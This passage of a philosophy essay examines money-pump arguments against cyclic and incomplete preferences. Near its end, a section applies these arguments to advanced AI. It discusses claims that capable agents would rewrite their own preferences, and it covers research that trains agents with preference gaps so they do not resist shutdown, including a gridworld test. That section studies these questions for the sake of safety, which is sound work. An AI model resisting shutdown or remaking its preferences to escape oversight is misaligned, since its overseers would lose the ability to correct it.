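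This reasoning depends on what she would do after refusing. But if refusing is irrational, an officer who has just refused has some evidence that she doesn't always choose rationally, and so a reason to doubt that she will do so the next morning. If she expected to blunder after refusing, refusing might even be the sensible choice.

Gustafsson therefore relies on a different series that he and Rabinowicz published in 2020. The broker asks for payment first. The officer holds nets. The table is easiest to read from the bottom row up.

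| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay £1 and the broker leaves | Nets less £1 | She would take surgery at offer 2 | Accept: she prefers nets less £1 to surgery |
| 2. Swap nets for surgery, free | Surgery | She would take schooling at offer 3 | Accept: she prefers surgery to schooling |
| 3. Swap nets for schooling, free | Schooling | Nets | Accept: she prefers schooling to nets |

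She pays £1 to keep nets, although she could have kept them for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so she never has to assume that she would choose rationally after an irrational choice. Suppose she could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. She would then take schooling, so refusing the second offer would mean getting schooling when she could have had surgery. That refusal would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could reach the second offer without choosing irrationally. She would accept it, so refusing the first would mean getting surgery when she could have had nets minus £1, which is also irrational. Rationality therefore requires her to pay at the first offer.

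The same design works for a cycle of any length, with one more offer for each extra option. Gustafsson also describes a longer series that costs the agent over $1,000,000, provided that small equal changes in money leave her cycle intact. He doesn't think the argument needs the larger sum, because paying anything for what she could have kept is enough.

Gustafsson accepts that the officer's payment is rational given her preferences. She knows that she would trade nets away later, so she cannot secure free nets at the first offer. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are the only reason she cannot get free nets.

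Brian Hedden defends the officer differently, by comparing her with the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does what is best for himself, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, yet neither is irrational. Perhaps the officer's earlier and later selves are in the same position. But the players fail to cooperate because they want different things, whereas the officer has the same preferences at every offer and knows each time what she has already done. People who shared all their preferences should be able to coordinate, but the cycle in hers prevents her from doing so.

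### Making a plan and keeping it

The officer could plan at the start to refuse all three offers, and then follow that plan. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. The difficulty arises at the third offer, when she holds nets but prefers schooling. Gustafsson considers several ways a plan might get her to refuse that offer, and rejects them all.

She might still prefer schooling but keep nets because she planned to. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preference at that moment already reflects everything she cares about. She made the plan to avoid paying the £1. By the third offer, paying it is no longer possible, and keeping to the plan only gets her a programme she likes less than schooling.

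Alternatively, making the plan might change her preferences so that she now prefers nets to the other two programmes, in which case her preferences are no longer cyclical. Or the plan might bind her, making her unable to accept the later offers, as the ropes made Odysseus unable to steer towards the Sirens. Gustafsson replies that binding herself is an extra option, which the original series does not include. If it did, binding herself could cost enough that she would reject it.

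She might also care, for its own sake, about sticking to her plans or not being exploited. Her choice at the third offer would then be between nets with the plan kept and schooling with the plan broken, and she might well prefer the first. Whether she may describe her options this finely is a large question. Gustafsson answers that a bare preference for not being exploited is irrational, like refusing to write off a sunk cost, because once she can no longer get something for free, it makes no sense to care that she once could have.

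All these replies rely on the principle that what it is rational for an agent to choose at any point depends only on the options she can still reach from there. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability. The principle is hard to fault for someone with orderly preferences. It is less obvious for the officer, who must choose against one of her preferences anyway if she faces all three programmes at once. A defender of cyclical preferences can ask why she may do this when the options are offered together but not when they are offered one at a time.

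### One choice or several

In a 2013 paper, Gustafsson argued that the series of trades was unnecessary. The head of department could offer Mr S. all three jobs at once. Whichever he took, he would be choosing one job while preferring another, and that is already irrational.

Piper disagreed, arguing in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014) that a single choice can't contain a cycle. If Mr S. makes only one choice, the job he takes is the one he most prefers, and there is no earlier choice for it to conflict with. To have a cycle, he must already have compared the jobs in pairs, which takes several occasions. So the pump can reveal inconsistency only across time. Piper still thinks a cyclical ranking is inconsistent and therefore irrational, whether or not anyone collects a bribe. She argues that rational choice depends on remembering past choices and planning future ones, which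 a theory confined to one moment leaves out.

As Piper acknowledges, her argument assumes that a person's choices determine their preferences. It is much less persuasive on other views of preference. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options a certain way when comparing them. People can have several dispositions at once even if they can display only one at a time, just as a sugar cube in a bowl is both soluble and flammable. If someone woke the officer and asked her to compare any two of the programmes, she would give her usual answer, so on this view she has the whole cycle of preferences even while asleep. Piper's argument does show that an observer who relies on choices alone needs to see more than one of them to detect the cycle.

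### Ahmed's stability account

Ahmed agrees that a series of choices can show someone to be irrational, but he judges the result by whether they would have refused it in a direct choice from everything available at the start. The result is usually considered bad if they prefer another available option to it. That is true of the officer whichever programme she ends up with, so it gives her no particular reason to change.

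His stability account counts a person's choices as rational if no series of decisions can lead her to such a result. In symbols, for every series T,

C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*).

Here T\* is the set of final outcomes of the series, C(T\*) is the set of those she would accept in a direct choice from T\*, and C\*(T) is the set of those her choices might lead to. He chose this definition because he wants a theory of rationality that gives irrational people a reason to change that they would recognise themselves. If someone fails the test, we can show her a series in which her choices frustrate her own ends. If she passes, she can reply that she always ends up with something she finds acceptable.

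Someone at a party might fail the minimal coherence criterion. Given a choice of none, one or two glasses of wine, he would choose one, but between any two of these amounts he always takes the larger. His host offers him a glass and, if he accepts, a second. If he takes the first, he will also take the second, so he will end up with none or two instead of the one he wanted. If he foresaw this, he would gladly let the host limit him to one.

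The account permits some cycles and excludes others, even when the preferences between pairs are the same. Suppose that in a direct choice from all three programmes the officer would accept only nets. If she instead chooses between two shortlists, one containing nets and schooling and the other surgery and schooling, she takes schooling from the first or surgery from the second. She would have refused both in the direct choice, so she fails the test. Now suppose that, with the same preferences between pairs, she would have accepted either nets or surgery in the direct choice. However we divide the three programmes into shortlists, at least one list must include surgery, and from any such list she takes either surgery or nets. She can therefore always reach a programme she finds acceptable.

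An officer who reasons this way can escape the broker who asks for payment first. Suppose that, choosing from everything available at the start, she would accept any of the three programmes but not nets less £1. She refuses the first offer because every outcome she can reach after refusing is acceptable. Gustafsson objects that she foresees getting surgery if she refuses, and that she prefers nets less £1 to surgery. Ahmed holds that she shouldn't compare those two as if they were the only outcomes, and that nobody could persuade her otherwise by appealing to her own ends. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

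Gustafsson's second reply is harder to resist. Suppose a fair draw will assign the grant to one of the three programmes. Before the draw, the officer can pay the broker £1 to leave. If she refuses, he will wait for the result and then offer to change it, for £2, to the programme she prefers to the one drawn. She would accept whatever the result: schooling if the draw gave nets, nets if it gave surgery, and surgery if it gave schooling. So if she refuses to pay the £1, she will have a one-in-three chance of each programme and end up £2 poorer. She therefore pays the £1, which gives her the same chances for £1 less, although she could have had them for nothing by refusing both offers.

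Here she can't assume that any result of refusing would be acceptable. If she would have turned down both of the costlier draws at the start, she seems to fail Ahmed's test, at least in the version for uncertain outcomes that he sketches in an appendix. To pass, she would have to find one of them acceptable from the start. She might say that the £2 draw is acceptable because she will be glad to have made the swap whatever the result. But the swaps only shuffle the programmes and leave her odds unchanged.

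### Reasonable cycles and the self-torturer

In *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022), Baumann gives an example of why someone might defend a cycle. Fred is hungry and can have a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 or a saltimbocca for $6. He prefers the spaghetti to the pizza and the saltimbocca to the spaghetti, because in each case he likes the food more and the extra $2 hardly matters to him. But $4 matters a good deal, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca.

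Baumann explains that Fred weighs differences, and that a $4 difference matters to him far more than twice as much as a $2 difference. In one illustration, Fred gains 0.3 in taste and loses 0.001 in money when he moves up one step on the menu, for a net gain of 0.299. When he goes from saltimbocca back to pizza, he loses 0.6 in taste but gains 0.799 in money, for a net gain of 0.199, so every move around the cycle is an improvement. Baumann argues that Fred isn't irrational, because he can't do anything better given his options. He would not say the same of someone who had cyclical preferences among fruits but cared only about taste.

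The arithmetic shows how a sensible person could acquire cyclical preferences, but the broker can still take his money. If anything, Fred's indifference to small sums makes him easy to exploit.

The philosopher Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer suggests that cyclical preferences can do serious harm even without a broker. In Ahmed's version, a man has a device attached to his body that he can turn up one setting a week for 100 weeks. Each increase brings him $10,000 and slightly more constant pain, too little for him to notice the difference, and he can never turn the device down again. Each week he prefers the next setting to his current one. After 100 weeks he has $1 million but is in agony, and he would give up all the money to be back at zero. His preferences form a cycle of 101 settings, and each preference seems reasonable.

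Chrisoula Andreou, in her 2023 book *Choosing Well*, holds that such preferences can be rational and that the mistake is to act on them every time. As Johanna Thoma (2024) explains Andreou's view in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, people not only compare options but also judge them to be terrible, good or great. Some of the self-torturer's settings are good and others terrible, but the boundaries are vague, so no single increase clearly takes him from good to merely okay. If he judges each week separately, he will never find the week in which to stop. Andreou's solution is to judge the rationality of the whole series of choices. Barring surprises, he must not end up in a worse category than he could have reached, even if that means refusing an increase he prefers.

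Thoma agrees that rationality can govern a series but doubts that it needs the extra categories. She points to a rule from the theory of tournaments. One option covers another if the agent prefers it both to the other and to everything she likes less than the other. The rule excludes covered options. In the basic pump, nets cover nets less £3, because the officer prefers free nets to the costlier ones, prefers both to surgery, and prefers schooling to both. The rule therefore excludes nets less £3 but lets her end up with any of the three programmes at a price she could not have avoided. Similarly, a setting with mild pain and a fair amount of money covers the agonising ones.

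The officer must apply this rule to everything available at the start. Gustafsson shows that she can still lose money if she applies it afresh at each offer. By the time she holds surgery, she can no longer get nets without paying, so no remaining option covers nets at a price. Anyone who uses the rule to defend cyclical preferences must therefore give up Decision-Tree Separability.

Giving it up has a drawback, because the self-torturer must then stop at some setting even though he prefers the next one. Suppose he decides in advance to stop at setting 20. When he gets there, he will prefer setting 21, and 20 was never special. Gustafsson raises a similar difficulty about stopping at an arbitrary point in an endless series of improving offers, since it isn't clear why someone should still care about that point once he reaches it. But the self-torturer can foresee that reasoning this way every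 week will lead to a lifetime of agony, and giving some weight to an arbitrary stopping point seems a small concession to avoid that.

### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

The pumps described so far do not work against preferences that violate full transitivity without forming a cycle. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste prefers three lumps of sugar to one but is indifferent between cups that differ by one lump. If she traded three lumps for two and then two for one, a broker could charge her to go back to three. But she is indifferent to the first two trades, so she may decline them. The upfront series fails for a similar reason, because backward induction can predict her choices only if she has a strict preference at every offer.

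Gustafsson turns such preferences into a cycle by adding a premise. One candidate is that any worsening breaks a tie: if someone is indifferent between X and Y, she prefers X to Y less a small charge. Suppose a second officer prefers nets to surgery and surgery to schooling but is indifferent between schooling and nets. If the charge is small enough, she still prefers nets less the charge to surgery. By the new premise, she also prefers schooling to nets less the charge. Her preferences among nets less the charge, surgery, and schooling therefore form a cycle, and the upfront series works on her after all.

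The premise is open to doubt because it is itself a limited form of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and stay indifferent when the Boston trip costs $1. Anyone who doubts transitivity will doubt the premise for the same reason. Gustafsson replies that indifference unchanged by a small cost behaves like a preferential gap, and a separate money pump works against people with such gaps, though that pump needs further premises.

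His other method uses lotteries to avoid the premise about ties. A fair draw gives the coffee drinker one of three cups, and she can choose which cup goes with each result.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery G | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Lottery H | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Lottery K | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

The coffee drinker prefers G's cup to H's on result 1 and is indifferent between them on the other two. If she prefers any lottery that is at least as good on every result and better on one, she prefers G to H. By the same reasoning she prefers H to K and K to G, so she has a strict cycle among lotteries. Preferring such a lottery seems reasonable, but she could fairly object that all three give her the same chances of the same cups, so she has no reason to prefer one to another.

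Both methods also assume that she ranks every pair of options, so they don't apply to someone with preferential gaps unless the argument against gaps succeeds first. The case against strict cycles needs none of these additional assumptions, which is one reason to make acyclicity the minimum requirement.

### A practical cost or a symptom

The money pump is a weak warning about losing money, since few people meet such brokers and those who do can stop paying once they notice the pattern. Gustafsson accepts this and does not claim that acyclic preferences are useful. He needs only the possibility of the upfront series and the principle that whether someone is rational cannot depend on her luck in the situations she meets. If the officer's preferences would force her into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational now, even if she never meets a broker. Someone who thinks that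 rationality is a matter of coping with the world as it is will reject that principle, so the argument gives her very little reason to consider cyclical preferences irrational.

To count against cyclical preferences, the loss must also be a case of exploitation, in which the agent pays for what she already had. Missing a better available result is not enough, because that can happen to someone whose preferences have nothing wrong with them. For example, a broker might offer an endless series of growing sums, on the condition that anyone who accepts them all must return everything and pay a fee. A person who simply prefers more money to less will want to accept each one, and wherever she stops, she could have had more. Gustafsson points out that rationality does not require her to accept every offer, since with foresight she would see that doing so ends in a loss. She may have to pass up a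 gain, but she never has to pay for what she already had.

Piper reads the original example differently. On her account, Davidson and his co-authors used the bribes to illustrate a fault already present in Mr S.'s preferences. He has no most-preferred job, and he would be just as irrational if his head of department were honest. The pump is then only a symptom of the fault, so the argument does not depend on how often people meet someone who could exploit them. But the fault then needs a description that does not mention the broker, and Thoma's work suggests one. She argues that people usually form preferences between options near the end of their deliberation, by combining what they care about in each, and that they can combine these things wrongly. The self-torturer cares about pain and money, and his preferences between settings may misrepresent how much he cares about each.

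That diagnosis fits some cycles better than others. Fred seems to know exactly what he cares about, and so does the officer, who can state her three criteria and apply them correctly. In her case, the pump exposes a conflict among preferences that she admits to having. She prefers free nets to nets that cost £1, and only her own willingness to trade prevents her from keeping the nets without paying. She cannot keep her cycle, act on each preference as it arises and be sure of never paying for what she already has. Gustafsson would have her give up the cycle, while Andreou would have her refrain from acting on some of her preferences.

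## Whether rational preferences must be complete

A doctor has two job offers, one on a hospital ward and one in a research laboratory, each paying £50,000 a year. After weeks of thought she prefers neither. The hospital then raises its offer by £500, and she still prefers neither, although she would like the extra money. She seems to have a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

This conclusion rests on the small-improvement argument. A is the hospital job at £50,000, A+ is the same job with the raise, and B is the research job. The doctor prefers A+ to A, so if she were indifferent between A and B, she would also prefer A+ to B, but she does not. Someone could object that indifference doesn't always carry over like this, since it does not for the coffee drinker who cares only about taste. But the coffee drinker's case depends on differences too small to notice, and the doctor can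 easily notice £500.

Gustafsson treats preferences as dispositions, so he can allow that the doctor may have a ranking she hasn't discovered yet. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he points out that a calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work out any sum on request, and completeness requires no more of a person than that. So someone who has never compared two jobs may still have a ranking of them. But the doctor has compared hers at length and still has no ranking.

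She will eventually sign one of the contracts, but this won't show that she ranked that job at least as high as the other, because she may just pick one. So researchers can easily miss gaps in people's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the preference data developers use to align AI systems generally come from people who had to say which of two alternatives they preferred and could not answer that the two were incomparable. Such data look complete even if people's preferences are not.

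*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. The paper shows that, under suitable assumptions, a set of utility functions can still represent incomplete preferences, although no single function can. Roughly, the doctor prefers one job to another only if every function in her set ranks it higher. She prefers neither the ward nor the laboratory because some of her functions rank the ward higher and others rank the laboratory higher.

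### The pump against gaps

Someone with a gap in her preferences can lose money even if her preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the doctor holds A+. A recruiter offers to swap it for B and, if she accepts, will then offer to swap B for A. She knows about both offers in advance. She has no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A, so she may accept both swaps. She then has the same hospital job she started with, but without the raise of £500 a year.

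If making either job slightly worse were enough for her to prefer the other, her preferential gap would work just like indifference, and the recruiter could not exploit it. The money pump works only if the gap remains when one job is made £500 worse.

The grants officer's cyclical preferences required her to pay the broker, but nothing requires the doctor to accept either swap. She might stop at B, and then the recruiter has only traded one job for another. Gustafsson agrees that this money pump is too weak to show that the doctor is irrational, and he builds a stronger one in two stages.

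He first argues that accepting the first swap is irrational, whatever she does afterwards. If she accepts both swaps, her choices are irrational taken together, because she knowingly gives up £500 she could have kept. If her beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the two choices must then be irrational by itself. It can't be the second, because by then A+ is gone and she has no preference between B and A, so it must be the first. Since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she goes on to do, accepting the first swap is irrational even if she would have stopped at B. More simply, the first swap can't get her anything she prefers to A+ and might lead to something worse, so she should be cautious and keep A+.

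That caution protects her from the simple pump but makes her vulnerable to a longer one. In the table, "hospital" is the job she holds at the start. None of the sums is large enough to settle her choice between the hospital and the laboratory. The table is again easiest to read from the bottom up.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay £100 and the recruiter leaves | Hospital less £100 | She might pay £200 at offer 2, or end up with research | Accept |
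| 2. Pay £200 and the recruiter leaves | Hospital less £200 | She would take research at offer 3 | Either |
| 3. Swap hospital for research | Research | She might take research less £100 at offer 4, or keep hospital | Accept |
| 4. Swap hospital for research less £100 | Research less £100 | Hospital | Either |

At offer 3, refusing might leave her with research less £100, which is worse than research, and it can't get her anything she prefers to research. Caution therefore requires her to accept. At offer 1, refusing might leave her with hospital less £200, and it can't get her anything she prefers to what accepting would give her. So she pays £100 for a job that she could have kept for nothing by refusing all four offers. She loses the money only because she is cautious about her own later choices, since a doctor who looked at each offer in isolation would have refused to pay for a job she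 already holds.

Besides most of what the pump against cycles assumes, this argument needs several further premises:

- A gap that survives a small loss on one side also survives a small loss on the other.
- Giving up A+ for B and then B for A is irrational as a series of choices.
- If someone whose beliefs and preferences are in order makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of the choices is irrational.
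- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person in fact does later.

The last premise has an odd consequence. Suppose the doctor has a rule of choosing research whenever she is torn, and is certain that she will follow it. She then knows that she will refuse the second swap if she accepts the first, so she seems to have no reason to be cautious. Gustafsson replies that his argument assumes nothing about her beliefs, so her certainty makes no difference. He suspects that the case seems puzzling because we think she would be irrational to break her rule at the second offer. But that thought conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, under which only her remaining options count.

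His arguments for full transitivity, the standard form of independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on whether the argument for completeness works. His money-pump argument against cyclic preferences does not assume it. Neither does his money-pump argument for a weaker form of independence, which says that mixing two options with a third never reverses a strict preference between them.

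### Remembering what one turned down

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy that stops these money pumps. An agent following it never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

In the simple pump, the doctor may swap A+ for B. She then refuses to swap B for A, because she has already turned down A+, which she prefers to A. She ends up with A+ or B, and neither is worse than what she started with. In the longer pump, she can refuse to pay £100. She then won't pay £200, since she has already turned down a cheaper way to keep the hospital job. At offer 3 she may take research or refuse it, and if she refuses it, she won't take research less £100 at offer 4. Refusing the first offer therefore leads either to research or to the hospital job at no cost, so she no longer has a later mistake to guard against or a reason to pay.

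The policy never makes her choose against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she thinks ahead. Suppose she turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. With foresight, she would have done this only if she did not prefer X to both. Now suppose the policy rules out Y because she prefers X to Y. Choosing Z would go against a preference only if she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, she would prefer X to Z as well as to Y, and would not have turned X down.

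The proof needs a stronger assumption than acyclicity. An officer might prefer nets to surgery and surgery to schooling but be unable to compare nets with schooling. If she swaps nets for schooling and the broker then offers her surgery, the policy requires her to keep schooling even though she prefers surgery. This is because she has already turned down nets, which she prefers to surgery.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a rule that handles her case and requires only Suzumura consistency, the condition that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. The agent looks at all the plans still open to it and rules out any whose result it likes less than another's. It then rules out any plan that it ranks as equal to one already ruled out. It may follow any remaining plan that did not lose to another at an earlier stage. The officer rules out schooling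 because of surgery and surgery because of nets, so she keeps nets from the start. The doctor rules out A because of A+ and may pick A+ or B. If she picks B, her preferences would allow A at the second offer, but she refuses it because it lost to A+ earlier.

Consistency is essential. For the coffee drinker, the rule eliminates one lump because she prefers three, then two lumps because they are equal to one, and then three lumps because they are equal to two, so she has no options left.

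Petersen proves that a consistent agent who follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds for agents who use backward induction, even when they are uncertain what will happen. It also holds for agents who choose the best-looking plan at each stage, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what they plan to do after it.

### The price of the policy

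Thornley's and Petersen's rules both make past options affect present choices. Suppose two doctors hold the research job and have the same preferences. The hospital offers each a hospital job at £50,000. One turned down the same job at £50,500 yesterday, and the other never had that offer. Under either rule, the first doctor must refuse and the second may accept, although they face the same choice.

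Gustafsson considers a similar rule, on which a person sticks to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He grants that if rationality required this, it would block his argument for completeness. He also grants that the rule avoids his objection to planning as a defence of cyclic preferences, because it never requires anyone to choose against a preference. But he can't see what would be irrational about departing from the plan. The £500 is gone whatever the first doctor does now, so it should matter to her no more than any other sunk cost.

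A defender of the policy could reply that the fault lies in the two swaps together. Gustafsson thinks such a fault could never guide anyone, because people choose one at a time. But when the second offer comes, the doctor can see that accepting it would complete a bad pair. Gustafsson says that if this makes accepting irrational, then a single choice is at fault. He can resist that conclusion only by appealing again to Decision-Tree Separability, which implies that the job she turned down no longer matters.

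The principle seems much less compelling here than in the case of cycles. If the officer with cyclic preferences keeps to a plan at the broker's last offer, she takes nets while preferring schooling. The doctor has no preference between the jobs in front of her, so she must choose in some other way. If she may toss a coin, it is hard to see why she may not use her memory of what she turned down. This lets her avoid a loss she cares about without giving up anything she prefers. The main practical drawback is that she has to remember her earlier options.

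Another worry is that the policy will gradually determine her choices. If she takes research without expecting any further offer, and the hospital then offers her A, she has to refuse it as if she preferred research to A, though she doesn't. After enough choices like this, she might act exactly as if her preferences were complete. Petersen shows that this effect has a limit. Suppose the doctor can rank hospital jobs by pay and laboratory jobs by pay, but can't compare any hospital job with any laboratory job. However many offers she turns down, the policy always allows her to choose either the best-paid hospital job or the best-paid laboratory job.

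### The claim about advanced AI

Some writers on AI safety have used money-pump arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a large family of "coherence theorems". On his account, an agent that avoids dominated strategies must act as if it had consistent utilities and probabilities, and so as if it maximised expected utility. He allows that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but a powerful machine might still look coherent to people because they might be unable to detect its remaining mistakes.

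One of Yudkowsky's examples is a hospital administrator who values some patients' lives differently from others'. Suppose the administrator lets eight old people die to save two children, and then twice lets one child die to save two old people. Compared with leaving the budget alone, he has saved the same number of children and four fewer old people. Yudkowsky concludes that unless we can view the administrator as weighing old and young lives at a consistent rate, he is needlessly losing lives in one group.

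An administrator whose ranking has a gap between the two groups can avoid this loss by following Thornley's policy of refusing, after the first trade, any trade that would leave him worse off than when he began. An observer may then find a rate that fits everything he did. But the administrator need not have had that rate in mind, and he might choose differently with a similar budget next year. So "acts as if" can be true of his actual choices even though he has no complete ranking.

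Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem has the conclusion these writers need. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and similar ones by Leonard Savage and others, show that an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser if its preferences meet certain axioms, but they are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they apply to degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves money pumps, which are arguments with disputable premises. Thornley's policy is a reason to dispute the money pump for completeness.

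The policy is also more useful against this prediction than against Gustafsson. Someone who defends gaps as rational must show that what the doctor turned down can make her next choice irrational, but a capable machine could keep its gaps without losing anything if it would in fact follow the policy.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the prediction, but for different reasons. He thinks pumps may well support completeness, transitivity and independence. He suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds when modelling an AI system's behaviour, though he doesn't argue for this. Continuity has only a near-pump. An AI system that gave infinite weight to infinite suffering might pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it, however small, and Bales sees no reason to assume that developers would train this out.

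He also doubts that advanced systems will be immune to pumps in general. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. A pump harms an agent only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can do so, and such a person could usually lie to the agent instead. Developers could also use the effort needed to make a system coherent to improve it in other ways. An AI system with cyclic preferences might even have a reason to pass them on. If it prefers C to A, it won't want to build a successor that pays to get A instead of C. Bales adds that any behaviour can count as maximising some utility function, so we can learn little from the prediction without further assumptions about what the system values.

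Bales still thinks that part of the argument survives, because pressure to make systems competent will probably push them closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet. This claim is much weaker than Yudkowsky's, but it seems proportionate to the evidence Bales has. As he admits, the majority-vote example gives little support to any view about machines.

### Whether capable agents would close their gaps

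John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* reports an argument by Nate Soares that an agent with gaps in its preferences will tend to make commitments, or change itself, in ways that complete them. It treats such an agent as a group of subagents that each have complete preferences and can make contracts with each other.

Suppose the administrator has one subagent that cares about children and another that cares about old people, and he changes his plans only when both agree. One of two equally likely epidemics will strike next year. In the first, he could move money to save three more children but one fewer old person. In the second, he could move money to save three more old people but one fewer child. Once the subagents knew which epidemic had struck, they would not agree to either move. But if he commits now to making whichever move becomes available, he will save, on average,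 one more child and one more old person. Both subagents want that commitment, and after making it he acts like someone who weighs the two groups at a fixed rate.

This shows that an agent with gaps has to plan across its choices to avoid waste, but not that the gaps disappear. The administrator could also commit to moving money only in the first epidemic, which would save an average of 1.5 more children and 0.5 fewer old people. Neither commitment is better for both groups, so he can still have a gap between them. Petersen's rule excludes only the plan of never moving money, because committing to both moves is better for both groups.

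Wentworth replied to Petersen that this offers little reassurance if the agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it chose the hay arbitrarily and might choose the water next time. Petersen wants to know which plans the agent finds acceptable, while Wentworth wants to know what it will do once it has chosen one.

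In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley suggests training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they stay useful but don't resist being shut down. Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between being shut down earlier or later has no reason to spend resources on influencing when it happens. If capable agents tend to develop complete preferences, the effects of this training might not last.

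*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a first test by Carissa Cullen and colleagues. They trained agents in gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which an agent moves between squares and can press buttons that make the game last longer. The reward encouraged an agent to choose each game length with equal probability and to perform well given that length. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both. However, an agent that was indifferent between the lengths could also choose them with equal probability. To find a gap in its preferences, one would have to make games of one length slightly more rewarding and see whether the probabilities stayed equal. The experiment shows that training can produce the behaviour Thornley wants in a very simple setting, but it can't show whether Soares is right, because a gridworld agent has little opportunity to rewrite its own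 preferences or commit itself in advance.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. Developers could instead build tool-like systems whose preferences cohere locally, without a single utility function that represents them all.

### Completeness and the minimum

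Minimal coherence should not require complete preferences. Anyone who is sure of Decision-Tree Separability has good reason to accept Gustafsson's careful argument for completeness. But a person with gaps in her preferences can avoid every loss in the money pumps in that argument without passing over an option she prefers. A person with cyclic preferences can avoid losing money to a broker who asks for payment first only by refusing a trade she wants at the time or by giving up one of her preferences.

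If an agent's preferences have gaps, someone who wants a guarantee against dominated strategies has a reason to require Suzumura consistency as well as acyclicity. Thornley's policy can conflict with a preference if strict preferences are merely acyclic, and Petersen's rule can eliminate every option if the agent has ties like the coffee drinker's. The doctor already satisfies Suzumura consistency, and she can continue to do so without deciding whether she prefers the ward or the laboratory.

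## Coherence as a condition of having preferences and as a requirement of reason

Money-pump arguments are based on what happens to someone who trades on their preferences. People who think hypothetical trades are irrelevant to rationality can still object to cyclic preferences on other grounds. Some philosophers hold that a person whose attitudes are incoherent enough has no preferences at all. Others accept that people have cyclic preferences but argue that reason requires them to give up at least one preference in the cycle.

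### Davidson on interpreting other people

Donald Davidson, who co-wrote the 1955 paper about Mr S. and the three jobs, spent several years testing theories of choice on people. He came to doubt that anyone had a clear idea of what would show such a theory to be false. His doubt arose from how we find out what other people prefer.

Suppose the grants officer had a predecessor who preferred nets to surgery and surgery to schooling, with no cycle. An interpreter offers her choices and watches what she does. If she turns down a grant that will pay for nets only if the health ministry approves, she may not care much about nets or may doubt that the ministry will approve. The interpreter could work out her beliefs or her preferences if he knew the other, but he starts out knowing neither.

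The philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926, and Davidson explains the solution in his 1971 talk *Psychology as Philosophy*. The interpreter looks for an event that the predecessor considers exactly as likely to happen as not. He offers her two gambles. One funds nets if it rains tomorrow and schooling if it doesn't, and the other funds schooling if it rains and nets if it doesn't. Because she prefers nets, she would take the first gamble if she thought rain likely and the second if she thought it unlikely. If she is indifferent between the gambles, and would be with any other two outcomes, she thinks rain and no rain equally likely.

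He can now use the weather to measure how much she values each programme. He sets nets at 1 and schooling at 0. If she is indifferent between surgery for certain and a rain gamble between nets and schooling, surgery is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If she is indifferent between deworming for certain and a rain gamble between nets and surgery, deworming is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. He can then use these values to measure her confidence p that the ministry will approve. Suppose she is indifferent between deworming for certain and a grant that pays for nets if the ministry approves and for schooling otherwise. Then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.75, so she thinks approval is 75% likely.

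The interpreter describes these gambles in words, so he also has to know what the words mean to her. Davidson points out that even when we record that a man chose an apple over a pear, we assume that he meant to point at the apple and believed he was choosing one. What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, so the interpreter again has two unknowns. He can separate them only by assuming that she is, by his standards, mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. Once he has this base of agreement, he can allow for mistakes.

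The interpreter cannot set nets at 1 and schooling at 0 for the officer, because she prefers schooling to nets, and no other numbers fit her cycle. He still knows which programme she takes from each pair, but he lacks the scale he used to measure her predecessor's beliefs, at least for gambles involving all three programmes.

### The comparison with length

In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson compares attributing attitudes to measuring length. If L(x, y) means that x is longer than y, then L is asymmetric and obeys the law

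L(x, y) and L(y, z) → L(x, z).

Applying the law requires a test of which rod is longer, such as laying two side by side and seeing which one sticks out. If sticking out guarantees that a rod is longer, there can't be three rods where the first sticks out past the second, the second past the third, and the third past the first.

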